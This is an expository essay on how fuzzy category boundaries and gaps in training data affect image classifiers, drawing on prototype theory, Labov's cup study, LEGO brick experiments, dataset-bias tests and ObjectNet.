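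Ben-Yami also criticises Waismann for seeming to think that only definitions can draw boundaries. Wittgenstein describes explaining a word by giving examples and intending the learner to take them in a particular way. Developers do something similar when they train a classifier on labelled pictures. A human learner usually has enough in common with the teacher to see how the teacher means the examples, but a classifier may separate the same examples by the carpet under the chairs.

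### Typical chairs and prototype theory

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, found a way to measure the overlapping similarities that Wittgenstein had described. They took six broad categories, including furniture, fruit and vehicles, with 20 items each. Each of 400 students listed the attributes of six items, with a minute and a half per item, so 20 students described each item. An attribute's weight was the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20. An item's family-resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights. If 12 of the 20 pieces of furniture have legs, "has legs" adds 12 points to each of those 12 items' scores.

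Four of the categories had only one attribute that applied to all 20 members, and two had none. Some of these attributes, such as "you eat it" for fruit, were also true of many things outside the category.

Other students had already rated each item's typicality, meaning how well it fitted their idea of the category. Chair ranked first in the furniture list and telephone last. The typicality rankings were close to the family-resemblance rankings, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order.

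The five most typical pieces of furniture had 13 attributes in common, while the five least typical had 2. For vehicles the numbers were 36 and 2. Rosch and Mervis thought this might explain why their students felt sure that all the members of a category had many attributes in common, even when every attribute they could think of had a counterexample. People who hear "furniture" think of chairs and tables, which do have a lot in common. This habit could easily mislead someone writing a definition or choosing training photographs from memory.

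Rosch and Mervis saw a "sampling problem" in categories such as chair, because the members are actual objects and their number is essentially unlimited. They didn't try to match real proportions. Two judges chose the most typical chair from a large pool of pictures, then the worst example that was still clearly a chair, and then 13 more at roughly equal steps in between. Thirty-two students rated the pictures for typicality, and ten others listed each picture's attributes. The correlation between the typicality ratings and the attribute data was 0.81 for chairs, 0.69 for lamps and 0.94 for cars. The judges had left out anything that was not clearly a chair, so the 0.81 applies to good and bad examples but not to doubtful ones.

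Prototype theory explains such results by supposing that people represent a category by a prototype, a summary of what its members are typically like, and count an object as a member if it is similar enough to the prototype. *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) describes three parts of such a representation: attributes, a measure of similarity and a threshold. A back, legs and a seat would each add to an object's similarity to the chair prototype, so a chair without a back could still meet the threshold. Strength on one attribute can make up for the lack of another, which GRUFF's multiplied scores did not allow.

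### Why typicality does not refute definitions

Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman raised a serious difficulty for this argument in *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (1983). They asked people to rate members of categories that have exact definitions, such as odd numbers. People rated 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, although they also agreed that being odd is not a matter of degree. (Waismann thought that mathematical concepts have no open texture, though Shapiro (2025) says this is not quite right.)

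"Chair" could have a definition even if people rate a dining chair as a better example than a kneeling chair. The ratings may reflect how familiar an object is or how easily it comes to mind, while something else determines whether it is a chair.

Hampton accepts this for words with explicit definitions. A woman is a grandmother if she is the mother of a parent, whereas white hair and home-baked cookies only make her a typical one. But he doubts that most everyday words have such definitions. In one of his earlier experiments, people read about an animal with zebra parents that was fed a special diet and now looked and behaved like a horse. Only a third of them said it was really a zebra, though all of them should have if "zebra" simply meant an animal with zebra parents. Hampton concedes that some may have believed the diet had changed the animal's physical nature.

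### Cups, bowls and changes of mind

Asking people to name borderline objects is a better test of whether a category has a sharp boundary. In a study the linguist William Labov published in 1973, people named drawings of vessels that varied in shape. As the vessels got wider, people gradually used "cup" less and "bowl" more. Jurafsky and Matsumoto explain that people were also more likely to call a vessel a bowl if it had food in it.

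Labov put the pattern into a formula. For the wider vessels, it works like this. Let the width be 1 + r times the depth. Up to a value r₁, people always say "cup", and beyond a larger value r₂ they never do. In between, the probability of "cup" is

(r₂ − r)/(r₂ − r₁).

The value of r₁ is the sum of contributions from whichever of eight features the vessel has, such as a single handle, a saucer and use for hot liquid food. As an invented example, suppose that r₁ is 0.5 and r₂ is 1.5 for a vessel with a handle. If the vessel is 1.9 times as wide as it is deep, r is 0.9 and the probability that it is called a cup is (1.5 − 0.9)/(1.5 − 0.5) = 60%. If removing the handle lowers r₁ to 0.25, the probability falls to (1.5 − 0.9)/(1.5 − 0.25) = 48%.

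This is the shape of one side of GRUFF's trapezoids. But GRUFF's corners stayed fixed regardless of the object's other properties, while in Labov's formula the probability starts to fall at a smaller width for a vessel without a handle. A programmer setting a maximum width for cups would need to know whether the vessel has a handle and whether it holds soup.

Wierzbicka (1984), in *Cups and mugs*, still set out to show that the meanings of everyday words can be captured in definitions. Labov's formula is arguably a definition too, with quite exact conditions, though it gives the probability that a speaker will use the word, not a yes-or-no answer.

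A gradual change across a group could also arise if each person has a sharp definition but the definitions differ. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, could test this because they had thirty students decide whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, then repeat the task about a month later. The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. On items of middling typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers.

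About 88% of the answers stayed the same, so the average student changed roughly 65 of the 540. Carelessness alone can't explain the changes, because it would have affected the chair and the cucumber as much as the bookends. Private definitions can't explain them either, unless people switch between definitions. A student might have thought about decorating a room the first time and about moving house the second. Even so, these changes are much better evidence against fixed definitions than typicality ratings are.

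"Furniture" is probably a harder category than "chair". Rosch and Mervis found that chairs have many more attributes in common than pieces of furniture do, so people may well disagree about a larger share of possible furniture than of possible chairs.

### Disagreement over image labels

An image label records somebody's decision, so the same disagreements enter the data that developers use to train and test classifiers. The most widely used version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories and gives each photograph one label. "Cup", "coffee mug" and "soup bowl" are separate categories, so only one label would count as correct for a photograph of one of Labov's borderline vessels.

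Several groups have rechecked the labels of ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 pictures commonly used to compare models. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (*Are We Done with ImageNet?*, 2020) collected new labels and allowed more than one per picture. Recent models' improvements were substantially smaller when measured with the new labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021) estimated that about 6% of the original labels were wrong. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (*When Does Dough Become a Bagel?*, 2022) reviewed the remaining mistakes of a few leading models one by one and judged that nearly half were not mistakes.

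Only some of these labelling problems are about the boundaries of categories. Many of the pictures show several objects, and some labels are plain errors, such as the wrong breed of dog. More careful labelling can fix those problems, but it can't settle whether a vessel is a cup or a bowl when careful people disagree. A majority vote will produce a label, but the label alone doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous or three to two.

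Even a small share of borderline pictures limits what a test can measure. Suppose 5% of the test pictures are borderline, and a new person agrees with the official label on 65% of them. If that person names every clear picture correctly, they will score 95% + (0.65 × 5%) = 98.25%. A classifier that scores 99% is not necessarily better at recognising objects than this person, because it may have learned how the labellers tend to label borderline pictures.

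### Choosing a population by purpose

A sample can be representative only of a particular population, and "all chairs" does not fully specify one. Suppose the city with a million chairs also has 50,000 beanbags, sawn-off tree stumps and similar objects that some residents call chairs and others don't. Under the narrowest definition of "chair", a proportional sample should contain none of these objects. Under the widest, they should make up 50,000/1,050,000, or 4.8%, of the sample. Coverage is uncertain too, because a training set without beanbags has a gap only if beanbags are chairs. This uncertainty applies only to borderline objects, so a training set with no dining chairs seen from behind has a gap under any of these definitions.

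Wittgenstein wrote that we can draw a boundary "for a special purpose", and developers can likewise define a category to suit their system's purpose. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of tomatoes, which belong with lettuce in a recipe but with oranges in biology. A removal firm that photographs a home to estimate the size of the van can count a beanbag as a chair, because it takes up about as much room. A fire inspector counting the seats fixed to a theatre's floor can leave beanbags out.

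However, telling people the purpose may not be enough to make them agree. Sixty students at the University of Chicago sorted 24 items for each of eight categories. One group was given no purpose, another a practical one such as a mail-order catalogue, and the third a technical one such as tax rules. The share of answers that went against the majority was similar in all three groups, at 18.6%, 17.1% and 18.0%. Tools were an exception, with disagreement falling from 24% to 17% when the purpose was a department store's stock database, perhaps because the students could picture where the store would keep each item.

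The removal firm would therefore do better to give its labellers written rulings as well as a purpose, for example that beanbags count as chairs but tree stumps in the garden don't. A page or two of rulings should cover most of the objects found in people's homes. When a labeller comes across something the rulings don't cover, such as a pair of locking leg braces, the firm can add a ruling and check whether any earlier labels need to change.

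## LEGO bricks: objects whose variety can be counted

John Tsotsos, a computer scientist at York University in Toronto, chose LEGO for a thought experiment about gaps in training data because a toy manufacturer can list all of its bricks. A removal firm will never have a complete list of chairs, however many rulings it writes about beanbags and tree stumps. Tsotsos and Luo published the first version of the thought experiment in 2021. Rouhani and Tsotsos revised it in *Effects of Biases in Geometric and Physics-Based Imaging Attributes on Classification Performance* (2025) and added an experiment with real networks.

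### Counting the bricks and their pictures

An online catalogue lists 141 colours and 520 types of classic brick, including 106 kinds of slope. If every type came in every colour, there would be 520 × 141 = 73,320 different pieces.

Rouhani and Tsotsos imagine a service that photographs bricks on a conveyor belt and sorts them to order. A customer might want 500 yellow bricks with fewer than six studs, the bumps on top. The camera looks straight down, the lighting never changes and the bricks never overlap. A brick can come to rest on different sides, and Rouhani and Tsotsos assume an average of three such poses. It can also point in any direction on the belt, which they divide into 72 orientations, 5 degrees apart. With one image for each combination, there are

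3 × 520 × 141 × 72 = 15,837,120

images. LEGO doesn't make all of these pieces. An estimate from the late 2000s put actual production at 6,800, counting each colour separately, which reduces the total to 3 × 6,800 × 72 = 1,468,800 images. (In six standard colours, 6,800 pieces would mean about 1,133 types, more than twice the catalogue's 520, so the two sources can't be counting the same things. The argument needs only rough totals.)

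A network could easily train on all 1.5 million images, and Rouhani and Tsotsos accept that a company would probably do so. They chose bricks because anyone who removes some of the images knows exactly what is missing.

Nobody could do the same for pictures in general. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with each pixel's red, green and blue simply on or off, has 3,072 on-off values, so there are 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, different pictures. (Both LEGO papers give this number as 10³⁰⁰, which is far too low.) Hardly any of these pictures look like a scene that a camera could capture, so it makes more sense to ask how many pictures people could tell apart.

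An early draft of *The Number of All Possible Meaningful or Discernible Pictures*, by the computer scientist Theo Pavlidis, counts meaningful pictures by dividing them into blocks. With 400 blocks and 100 possible contents for each, there are 100⁴⁰⁰, or 10⁸⁰⁰, possible pictures. For pictures that people can tell apart, Pavlidis settled in 2009 on a lower bound of 5³⁶, or about 1.5 × 10²⁵. That is about 10¹⁸ times the size of ImageNet, which had 14,197,122 images in 2010. No one could therefore check a training set for gaps by comparing it with every possible picture. These figures don't show how many training images a recogniser needs, however, because networks correctly label many pictures unlike any single one they trained on.

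### Leaving out one value at a time

The thought experiment starts with a network that has trained on every brick image and gets fewer than 18 in a million wrong, which is the share of newly made LEGO pieces that fail the company's quality standards. Rouhani and Tsotsos then imagine training the same network again without one colour, size, orientation, pose or shape.

Suppose the training images include no yellow bricks. Rouhani and Tsotsos argue that the network can't construct yellow from the colours it has learned, because yellow is a primary colour, which no mixture of other colours can produce. Every yellow brick then goes into the wrong bin, and if the six standard colours are equally common, the error rate is one sixth, or 0.1667. They make the same argument for red and blue, but allow that the network might construct green, black and white from the other colours. On a belt that carries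 600 bricks a second, an error rate of 0.000018 means about one mistake every 93 seconds, while a missing primary colour would cause 100 mistakes every second.

To estimate the effect of a missing pose, Rouhani and Tsotsos consider a cube. A viewer can see one face (6 views), two faces that meet at an edge (12) or three that meet at a corner (8), for a total of 26 views. Each face appears in nine of them: once alone, four times with one neighbour and four times with two. A network that had never seen one of the faces would lack 9 of the 26 views, or 35%. Rouhani and Tsotsos suppose that the network could recognise most bricks by their similarity to others, but they count 132 types, out of about 1,130, that have no similar brick. Treating all 132 as errors gives an error rate of about 12%.

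Neither figure quite suits the conveyor belt. A camera pointing straight down at a cube captures essentially one face, so the 26 views are not equally likely. Only a third of the images of the 132 odd bricks show the missing pose, so if the network still recognises those bricks in their other two poses, the error is about 4%.

Bricks have between 1 and 54 studs, so leaving out one stud count affects about 21 types, an error of 1.9%. Leaving out the smallest family of shapes, with 22 types, also gives an error of 1.9%. (Rouhani and Tsotsos put it at 0.65%, but they didn't multiply by the three poses.) A missing orientation adds no error, because developers can rotate the pictures they have. Altering existing pictures to make new training examples is called augmentation.

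Except for orientation and the three mixable colours, every gap exceeds the tolerance at least a thousandfold. But the tolerance is extremely strict, and it comes from moulding bricks, not sorting them. Even with no gap in its training data, a sorter that was right 99% of the time would have an error rate more than 500 times the tolerance. To show with 95% confidence that a sorter met the tolerance, a tester would need it to sort about 166,000 bricks without a mistake.

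The estimates also assume that a network fails on nearly every affected brick, so they are useful for finding which gaps could do the most harm, but not for predicting how a network would perform.

### Whether a network can learn a colour it has never seen

The claim about yellow is the boldest and weakest part of the argument. Red, blue and yellow are the primary colours of traditional paint mixing, but a digital picture stores each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow is a lot of red and green with little blue. Training on red bricks and green bricks therefore exposes a network to both of yellow's main components.

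An ordinary classifier would probably still fail on yellow bricks, for a different reason. It has an output for "yellow", but "yellow" was never the right answer during training, so training pushed that output's score down on every picture. The same would happen with green, black or white. If this is the real obstacle, leaving out any one of the six colours makes the classifier fail on a sixth of the bricks, whether or not that colour is primary.

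Developers who know that yellow is missing can get round this obstacle by recolouring pictures of red bricks on a computer and labelling them "yellow". Rouhani and Tsotsos object that developers rarely base augmentation on an analysis of what their data lack, and that it can have side effects. For example, rotating a picture also changes the apparent direction of the light. These are good reasons to be careful, but they don't make the colour unlearnable. The objection is stronger for poses, because recolouring or rotating a flat picture can't reveal the underside of a brick.

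Pretraining is another way around the problem. The network in the thought experiment starts with no training relevant to the task. CLIP's training pictures must include plenty of yellow things described as yellow, so CLIP may be able to label a yellow brick without having been trained on one. But it still made errors on the unseen combinations that Uselis and colleagues tested, and a sorter allowed only 18 mistakes in a million could tolerate very few of them.

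### Networks trained on incomplete sets of bricks

Photographs from the internet are poorly suited to testing such claims because researchers can't control the viewpoints, as Spandan Madan explains in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, a video from CBMM, a research centre at MIT. Rouhani and Tsotsos avoided this problem by generating their images with 3D graphics software. They rendered each of about 837 clearly different brick models in 21 colours and three poses, from 81 camera angles, producing nearly 4.3 million images.

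Rouhani and Tsotsos tested three kinds of network: VGG16, an older, well-studied design; YOLOv8, a popular object detector; and a vision transformer, a newer design that divides a picture into patches. Each network had to name the brick model. For each experiment, they removed certain values from the training images and then measured accuracy on two sets of new pictures. The control pictures left out the same values, while the test pictures showed only those values. The table lists control accuracy first.

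| Missing from the training images | VGG16 | YOLOv8 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricks lying on their side | 90% → 8% | 64% → 4% | 89% → 3% |
| A range of colours | 82% → 33% | 62% → 20% | 58% → 2% |
| A tenth of the brick models | 80% → 68% | 77% → 63% | 87% → 77% |
| Four of 21 brick sizes | 97% → 97% | 92% → 78% | 92% → 55% |
| Nine of 81 camera angles | 73% → 79% | 70% → 80% | 92% → 97% |

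The missing pose did even more damage than the thought experiment suggested. The networks got 92% to 97% of the sideways bricks wrong, so if the three poses were equally common, this gap alone would cause errors on nearly a third of all bricks, not 12%. Yet the training images showed bricks both upright and upside down, from many angles, so the networks had probably seen most of the faces before, just not in those positions. (Photographs of household objects in unusual positions have caused classifiers similar trouble.)

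The colour experiment tested whether networks could recognise a familiar brick shape in an unfamiliar colour. The networks named the brick model, not its colour, so the result doesn't show whether a network can learn yellow without examples. All three networks did badly, although colour was irrelevant to the right answer. Judging by the number of images, Rouhani and Tsotsos left about eight of the 21 colours out of training, mostly near red. The range of hues they report doesn't fit those numbers, so it isn't clear exactly which colours were missing.

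The networks did slightly better on the missing camera angles than on the familiar ones. The nine missing angles formed a block in the middle of a grid with 10-degree steps, so each was within about 20 degrees of a training view. Rouhani and Tsotsos suspected that the variety of slopes and curves among the bricks had also helped. When they repeated the experiment with YOLOv8 on plain rectangular bricks, the model's accuracy fell from 99% on the control pictures to 66% on the missing angles.

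The size and shape results need more caution. A classifier can't name a brick model that it has no label for, so after the first round of training Rouhani and Tsotsos trained the networks further on the full collection. The networks had therefore seen the "missing" bricks before the test. The drops in accuracy show how well features learned from some bricks carry over to others, and VGG16's accuracy did not drop in the size experiment.

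None of this tests the factory's tolerance, because even without any gap, the best control result was 97% accuracy, an error rate more than 1,600 times too high. All the pictures were also computer-generated. *Photos and rendered images of LEGO bricks* (Boiński, 2023) describes a separate collection from Gdańsk University of Technology with around 155,000 real photographs and nearly 1.5 million renders, so somebody could try a similar experiment with real photographs.

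Rouhani and Tsotsos recommend that every data set come with a "Bias Breakdown", a table of the gaps its makers considered, the gaps they ruled out by design and the likely effect of each on performance. The table for their own thought experiment lists combinations of missing attributes among the gaps they did not evaluate.

### Covering every pair but not every triple

In combinatorial interaction testing, software testers treat each setting of a program as a factor with a fixed list of values. They choose tests that include every pair of values, or every triple, without running every full combination. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies this method to training data. The t-way coverage of a data set is the fraction of possible combinations of t values that appear in it.

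The sorting service has three factors besides the type of brick: 6 colours, 3 poses and 72 orientations. For one type of brick, that makes 6 × 3 × 72 = 1,296 full combinations, or triples. There are far fewer pairs:

- 6 × 3 = 18 pairs of a colour and a pose;
- 6 × 72 = 432 pairs of a colour and an orientation;
- 3 × 72 = 216 pairs of a pose and an orientation.

A set of 432 images can include all 666 pairs. One way to build it is to photograph each colour once in each orientation, numbering the colours from 0 to 5, the orientations from 0 to 71 and the poses from 0 to 2. The pose for each image is the remainder when the sum of its colour and orientation numbers is divided by three. Each colour then appears in every pose 24 times, and each orientation appears in every pose twice. A smaller set could not include every pair, because each image shows only one of the 432 pairs of colour and orientation.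 Pairwise coverage is 100%, but 864 of the 1,296 triples, or two thirds, never appear.

Whether the missing triples matter depends on what causes errors. According to *TestifAI* (2026), this kind of testing assumes that most failures involve only a few factors. If the sorter fails on all upside-down yellow bricks, 24 of the 432 images will reveal it. If it fails only on upside-down yellow bricks at 45 degrees, because the lamp reflects off them into the camera, the set has a one-in-three chance of including an image of that combination.

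If the set doesn't include it, nothing in the training data will hint at the problem. *Stable but Hidden* (2026) gives a formula for this situation. Suppose that some effect of strength λ occurs only in combinations missing from the training data. The training data are then the same whatever λ is, and so is the trained model. The error over the cases used to judge the model, however, changes by

aλ + bλ².

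Here b is the average squared size of the effect at strength 1, and a depends on whether the effect adds to errors the model was already making or cancels them. In the experiments a was positive, so the error kept growing with λ while the model and its training data stayed the same.

Full pairwise coverage also depends on how people define the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for systems that answer questions about pictures. Combining pose and orientation into a single factor, "position", would give it 3 × 72 = 216 values, and covering every pair of colour and position would then take all 1,296 images. People also have to choose how finely to divide continuous quantities into separate values. If pose and orientation stayed separate but orientations were 1 degree apart instead of 5, covering the pairs would take 2,160 images.

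There is some evidence that coverage helps. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites an earlier study in which the data set with greater coverage produced the better model. But coverage can stay high despite a serious gap. Removing every yellow brick from the 432 images lowers pairwise coverage only to 89%, since 591 of the 666 pairs remain. Coverage also counts all missing combinations equally, whether or not they closely resemble something in the training data.

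### Distance from the training data

*A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (Jiang, Chao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much that resemblance matters, using networks that read bar charts instead of recognising objects. Each network estimated the height of the shorter of two marked bars as a fraction of the taller. The possible answers ran from 0.06 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, and the researchers controlled which of these 94 values appeared in the 60,000 training images.

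They chose the training values in four ways: at random, as far apart as possible, as far as possible from the test values, or only from the lower part of the range. With 28 values, random and spread-out choices both gave an average error of 0.011. With only three, the error was 0.146 for random values and 0.073 for spread-out ones. Networks trained only on low values stayed accurate within that range, but their errors grew almost linearly beyond it.

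For each of 80 training runs, Jiang and colleagues calculated the average distance from a test value to the nearest training value. The correlation between this distance and the error was 0.98. It was 0.94 when they varied the heights of the bars instead of the ratios, and 0.97 in two other tasks, counting cells and counting the nodes of a network diagram.

This fits the brick results reasonably well. The missing camera angles were close to angles in the training images and caused little trouble, whereas a brick on its side was a quarter turn from either familiar pose. But while the distance between two ratios can be found by subtraction, there is no agreed measure of the distance from a dining chair to a kneeling chair. Two dining chairs on different carpets could easily be further apart on a pixel-based measure than a dining chair and a kneeling chair.

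Pretrained models may represent an unfamiliar view in much the same way as a familiar one. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, tested this with eight pretrained models, including CLIP and several image generators. The pictures showed a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. The software adjusted the camera as it moved so that the centres of the spheres stayed at the same two points in the picture. Ding left the models unchanged and fitted a linear formula to estimate the viewing direction from their internal numbers. For comparison, a small network estimated the direction from the measured sizes and positions of the spheres and their shadows.

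Ding fitted all of these on cameras that moved in circles around the spheres, then tested them on elliptical paths in new scenes. The comparison network did about as well as the formulas based on the pretrained models only near the training cameras, where its average error was 2.4 degrees. Far from those cameras, its error rose to 63 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing. The formulas' error there was only 6 to 8 degrees for seven of the eight pretrained models and 22 degrees for the eighth, Stable Diffusion 3.

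Some viewpoints were missing from the pictures used to fit the formula, but Ding notes that similar ones may well have been in the models' pretraining data, so the result doesn't show that the models can handle views missing from all of their data. The result also depended on the objects. With cylinders instead of spheres, the formulas for the two models that Ding examined most closely, PixArt-α and DINOv2, failed far from the training cameras. The top of a cylinder shows the viewing direction, but its appearance also changes with the height of the camera, and the training pictures didn't include the distant cameras' combinations of height and direction. With scanned household objects, two of the image generators had errors above 90 degrees, which is worse than guessing.

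## ObjectNet: familiar objects in unfamiliar positions

Rouhani and Tsotsos removed viewpoints of their bricks on purpose, whereas ImageNet's makers left many out unintentionally because of how they collected the pictures. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, list search engines as the source of ImageNet's pictures. Its makers searched for each category by name and hired online workers to check that the results showed the right thing.

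A picture of a chair reached ImageNet only if somebody chose to photograph the chair and put the picture online, and a search engine ranked it as a good match for the word "chair". All of these choices favour a chair that stands upright, in decent light, in a room where people expect chairs. Chairs also fall over, and removal firms stack them upside down, but few people photograph them in those positions, and those who do probably won't caption the picture "chair".

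Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, use the term "capture bias" for photographers' habit of taking pictures of objects in similar ways. They use "selection bias" for the over-representation of certain kinds of picture in a data set, such as street scenes or keyword search results. Collecting more pictures in the same way doesn't correct either bias.

### Telling data sets apart

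Two fair samples of the same population should be hard to tell apart. Torralba and Efros used this idea to test 12 data sets, including ImageNet. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 pictures from each to identify which data set a picture came from, then tested it on new pictures. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing.

The data sets' different aims explain part of this result, since some consisted of city scenes and others of single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test with pictures of cars from five data sets, cropped so that little else was visible. The classifier was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. ImageNet had many racing cars, and Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side.

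These preferences made the data sets worse for training. Torralba and Efros trained a car classifier on each of six data sets and measured its average precision, a score that is high when pictures with cars rank above pictures without them. The classifiers averaged 53.4% on new pictures from the data set they were trained on and 27.5% on pictures from the other five.

Developers have since built far larger collections, partly in the hope of reducing such biases. Liu and He repeated the test with three of them: YFCC, with 100 million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr; CC, with 12 million captioned pictures from the internet; and DataComp, with a billion captioned pictures from a crawl of the web. A network trained on a million pictures from each correctly named the source of new pictures 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers who tried the same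 task averaged 45.4%, although they could browse the labelled training pictures for as long as they liked. When Liu and He instead drew three random samples from a single data set, the network did no better than chance on new pictures, as it should with fair samples.

It was less clear which features the network had used. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) investigated this by removing most of the information from the pictures and training a new classifier on what was left.

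| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 82.0% |
| Outlines of the objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel | 73.1% |
| A computer-written sentence about the picture | 63.8% |
| Boxes with the names of the objects | 61.9% |
| The picture's average colour | 48.5% |

Zeng and colleagues concluded that the data sets differ mainly in what they show. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) disagree in *What Are We Really Measuring?*. The three collections store pictures at different sizes, and resizing them all to the same size leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. The researchers gave three trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and the networks assigned 75–83% of them to DataComp. Shrinking every picture to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to the final size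 weakens the traces, and doing so reduced accuracy on real pictures from 84–87% to 68–72%.

They also had a program sort the pictures into three groups by content, without labels showing which data set each picture came from. The groups matched the data sets for only 47% of the pictures.

The resizing traces are clearly real, and they help explain how a network with only 7,000 parameters could beat Liu and He's researchers by 27 points. But written sentences contain no such traces, and they alone were enough for 63.8% accuracy. The 47% probably understates the differences in content, because a program that sorts pictures into three groups will use the most obvious differences, which may not be the ones between the data sets. Saleknia and Sabokrou themselves found that the correctly sorted pictures had distinct themes, with CC's mostly showing people, clothes and indoor scenes, DataComp's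 resembling product photographs, and YFCC's largely showing outdoor views.

For someone training a chair recogniser, the themes matter more than the resizing traces because the themes affect which chairs appear in the training images and in what settings. However, such a test can only show that data sets differ from each other. Torralba and Efros point out that measuring a data set against the visual world would require a sample of that world, which could also be biased.

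### Photographing objects in random positions

In *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues tried to avoid the effects of photographers' habits by telling them how to place each object. The team hired workers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to photograph things in their own homes.

A worker chose one of ten suggested objects. The instructions described the object in a few words but showed no example, to avoid steering people towards a particular design. The worker's phone then displayed a box with two labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and an animation of the box turning into the required position. The worker moved the object to a given room, held or propped it up in that position, lined it up with the box on the screen and photographed it from a given angle.

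Barbu and colleagues randomly varied the room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), the camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and the object's rotation (50 possibilities), which gives 4 × 3 × 50 = 600 combinations. A category has about 160 pictures on average, so a typical category covers at most 27% of the combinations, but which ones are missing depends on chance rather than on photographers' preferences.

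The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 pictures, of which Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000. Many of the rejected pictures were photographs of a screen, taken by workers who didn't own the object. The researchers had started with 420 categories of household objects and ended with 313 after dropping things that were rare, dangerous, private or hard to move, such as beds. ImageNet also has 113 of these categories, so classifiers trained on ImageNet could be tested on those categories without training on new labels.

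ObjectNet tests coverage, and its proportions are very different from those of a home. Workers received requests for all 50 rotations about equally often, so relatively few of its chairs should be upright. A classifier that scores badly on ObjectNet therefore won't necessarily do as badly in a kitchen, where nearly all the chairs are upright. Barbu and colleagues say that many applications will perform much worse than results on traditional data sets would indicate. That may be true, but ObjectNet can't show how much worse.

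The researchers also didn't choose the objects themselves at random. Workers photographed whatever chair they had, so rare designs such as kneeling chairs are probably still missing. The researchers didn't control for country either, although household objects differ between rich and poor homes.

Barbu and colleagues tested six well-known classifiers from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet. Their accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet pictures of the same 113 categories. ResNet-152, a widely used network from 2016, got 29% of the ObjectNet pictures right. The newer classifiers did better on both data sets, but the gap between the two scores did not narrow.

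### Which changes did the damage

Barbu and colleagues broke down ResNet-152's results by room, rotation and camera angle. Accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 15 points for room, 20 for rotation and 15 for camera angle. These differences can't be added up to explain the 40-to-45-point gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet, because they compare settings within ObjectNet.

There is also a statistical problem. Each category had its own ranking of rooms from best to worst, and the researchers averaged the results by rank. But some room will come out best even if the room makes no difference. A shared category has about 164 pictures, or 41 per room. If the true accuracy is 29% in every room, each measured accuracy has a standard error of

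√(0.29 × 0.71 / 41) = 7.1 points,

and the best of four such measurements exceeds the worst by 2.06 standard errors on average, which is about 15 points. Categories that the network nearly always got wrong would show a smaller difference, but luck could still account for much of the reported effect of the room. The same calculation gives about 10 points for the camera angle. Rotation is even harder to judge from these figures, with only about three pictures per category for each setting.

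The paper also reports that accuracy mostly recovers with only the better settings. This result has the same weakness, because picking the best settings after seeing the scores also picks those that scored well by chance. Experiments that change one factor at a time are better evidence.

Retraining provides more convincing evidence. Barbu and colleagues normally forbid training on ObjectNet, but for this experiment they retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the pictures and tested it on others. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with 8 pictures per category, 45% with 16, and 50% with 64. On 11 other data sets, 8 pictures per category had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. A few examples let a network adjust to patterns peculiar to a new data set, but ObjectNet was built to have fewer of them. Retraining only the last layer can't teach a network new visual features, though,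 so the experiment doesn't rule out a larger gain from more thorough training.

### Borji's objection about clutter

Ali Borji, a computer vision researcher, thought that part of the fall in accuracy came from the labelling rule rather than the objects' positions. The classifiers had to give one label to an entire photograph, even if it showed several objects (Borji, 2020, *ObjectNet Dataset*). If a worker photographs a banana on a kitchen counter and the classifier labels the photo "toaster", it may have correctly recognised a toaster that was also on the counter.

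Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures of the 113 shared categories and ran six classifiers on only the boxed areas. Their accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than on the whole pictures. One classifier's accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

That gain is measured against Borji's own results for whole photographs. These were lower than the results of Barbu and colleagues, whose code was not yet available. Measured against the original figures, cropping recovered about 10 to 15 points of the 40 to 45 point fall, leaving a gap of 25 to 35 points. Borji also estimated that if the original code gained 30 points from cropping, a gap of at least 15 points would remain.

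The comparison slightly favors the classifiers, because Borji compared cropped ObjectNet pictures with uncropped ImageNet ones. ImageNet also has pictures with several objects, so cropping them might raise that score too. Besides removing other objects, cropping enlarges the target object and removes most of the background, so the 10 to 15 points can't all be attributed to unfair scoring.

Borji agreed with the main conclusion that the classifiers did badly on ObjectNet. He found some wrong labels and several pictures he considered very hard for people to recognize, including one of a tennis racket and one of a shovel, but there seem to be too few of these to explain a gap of this size.

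### Rotated objects without a background

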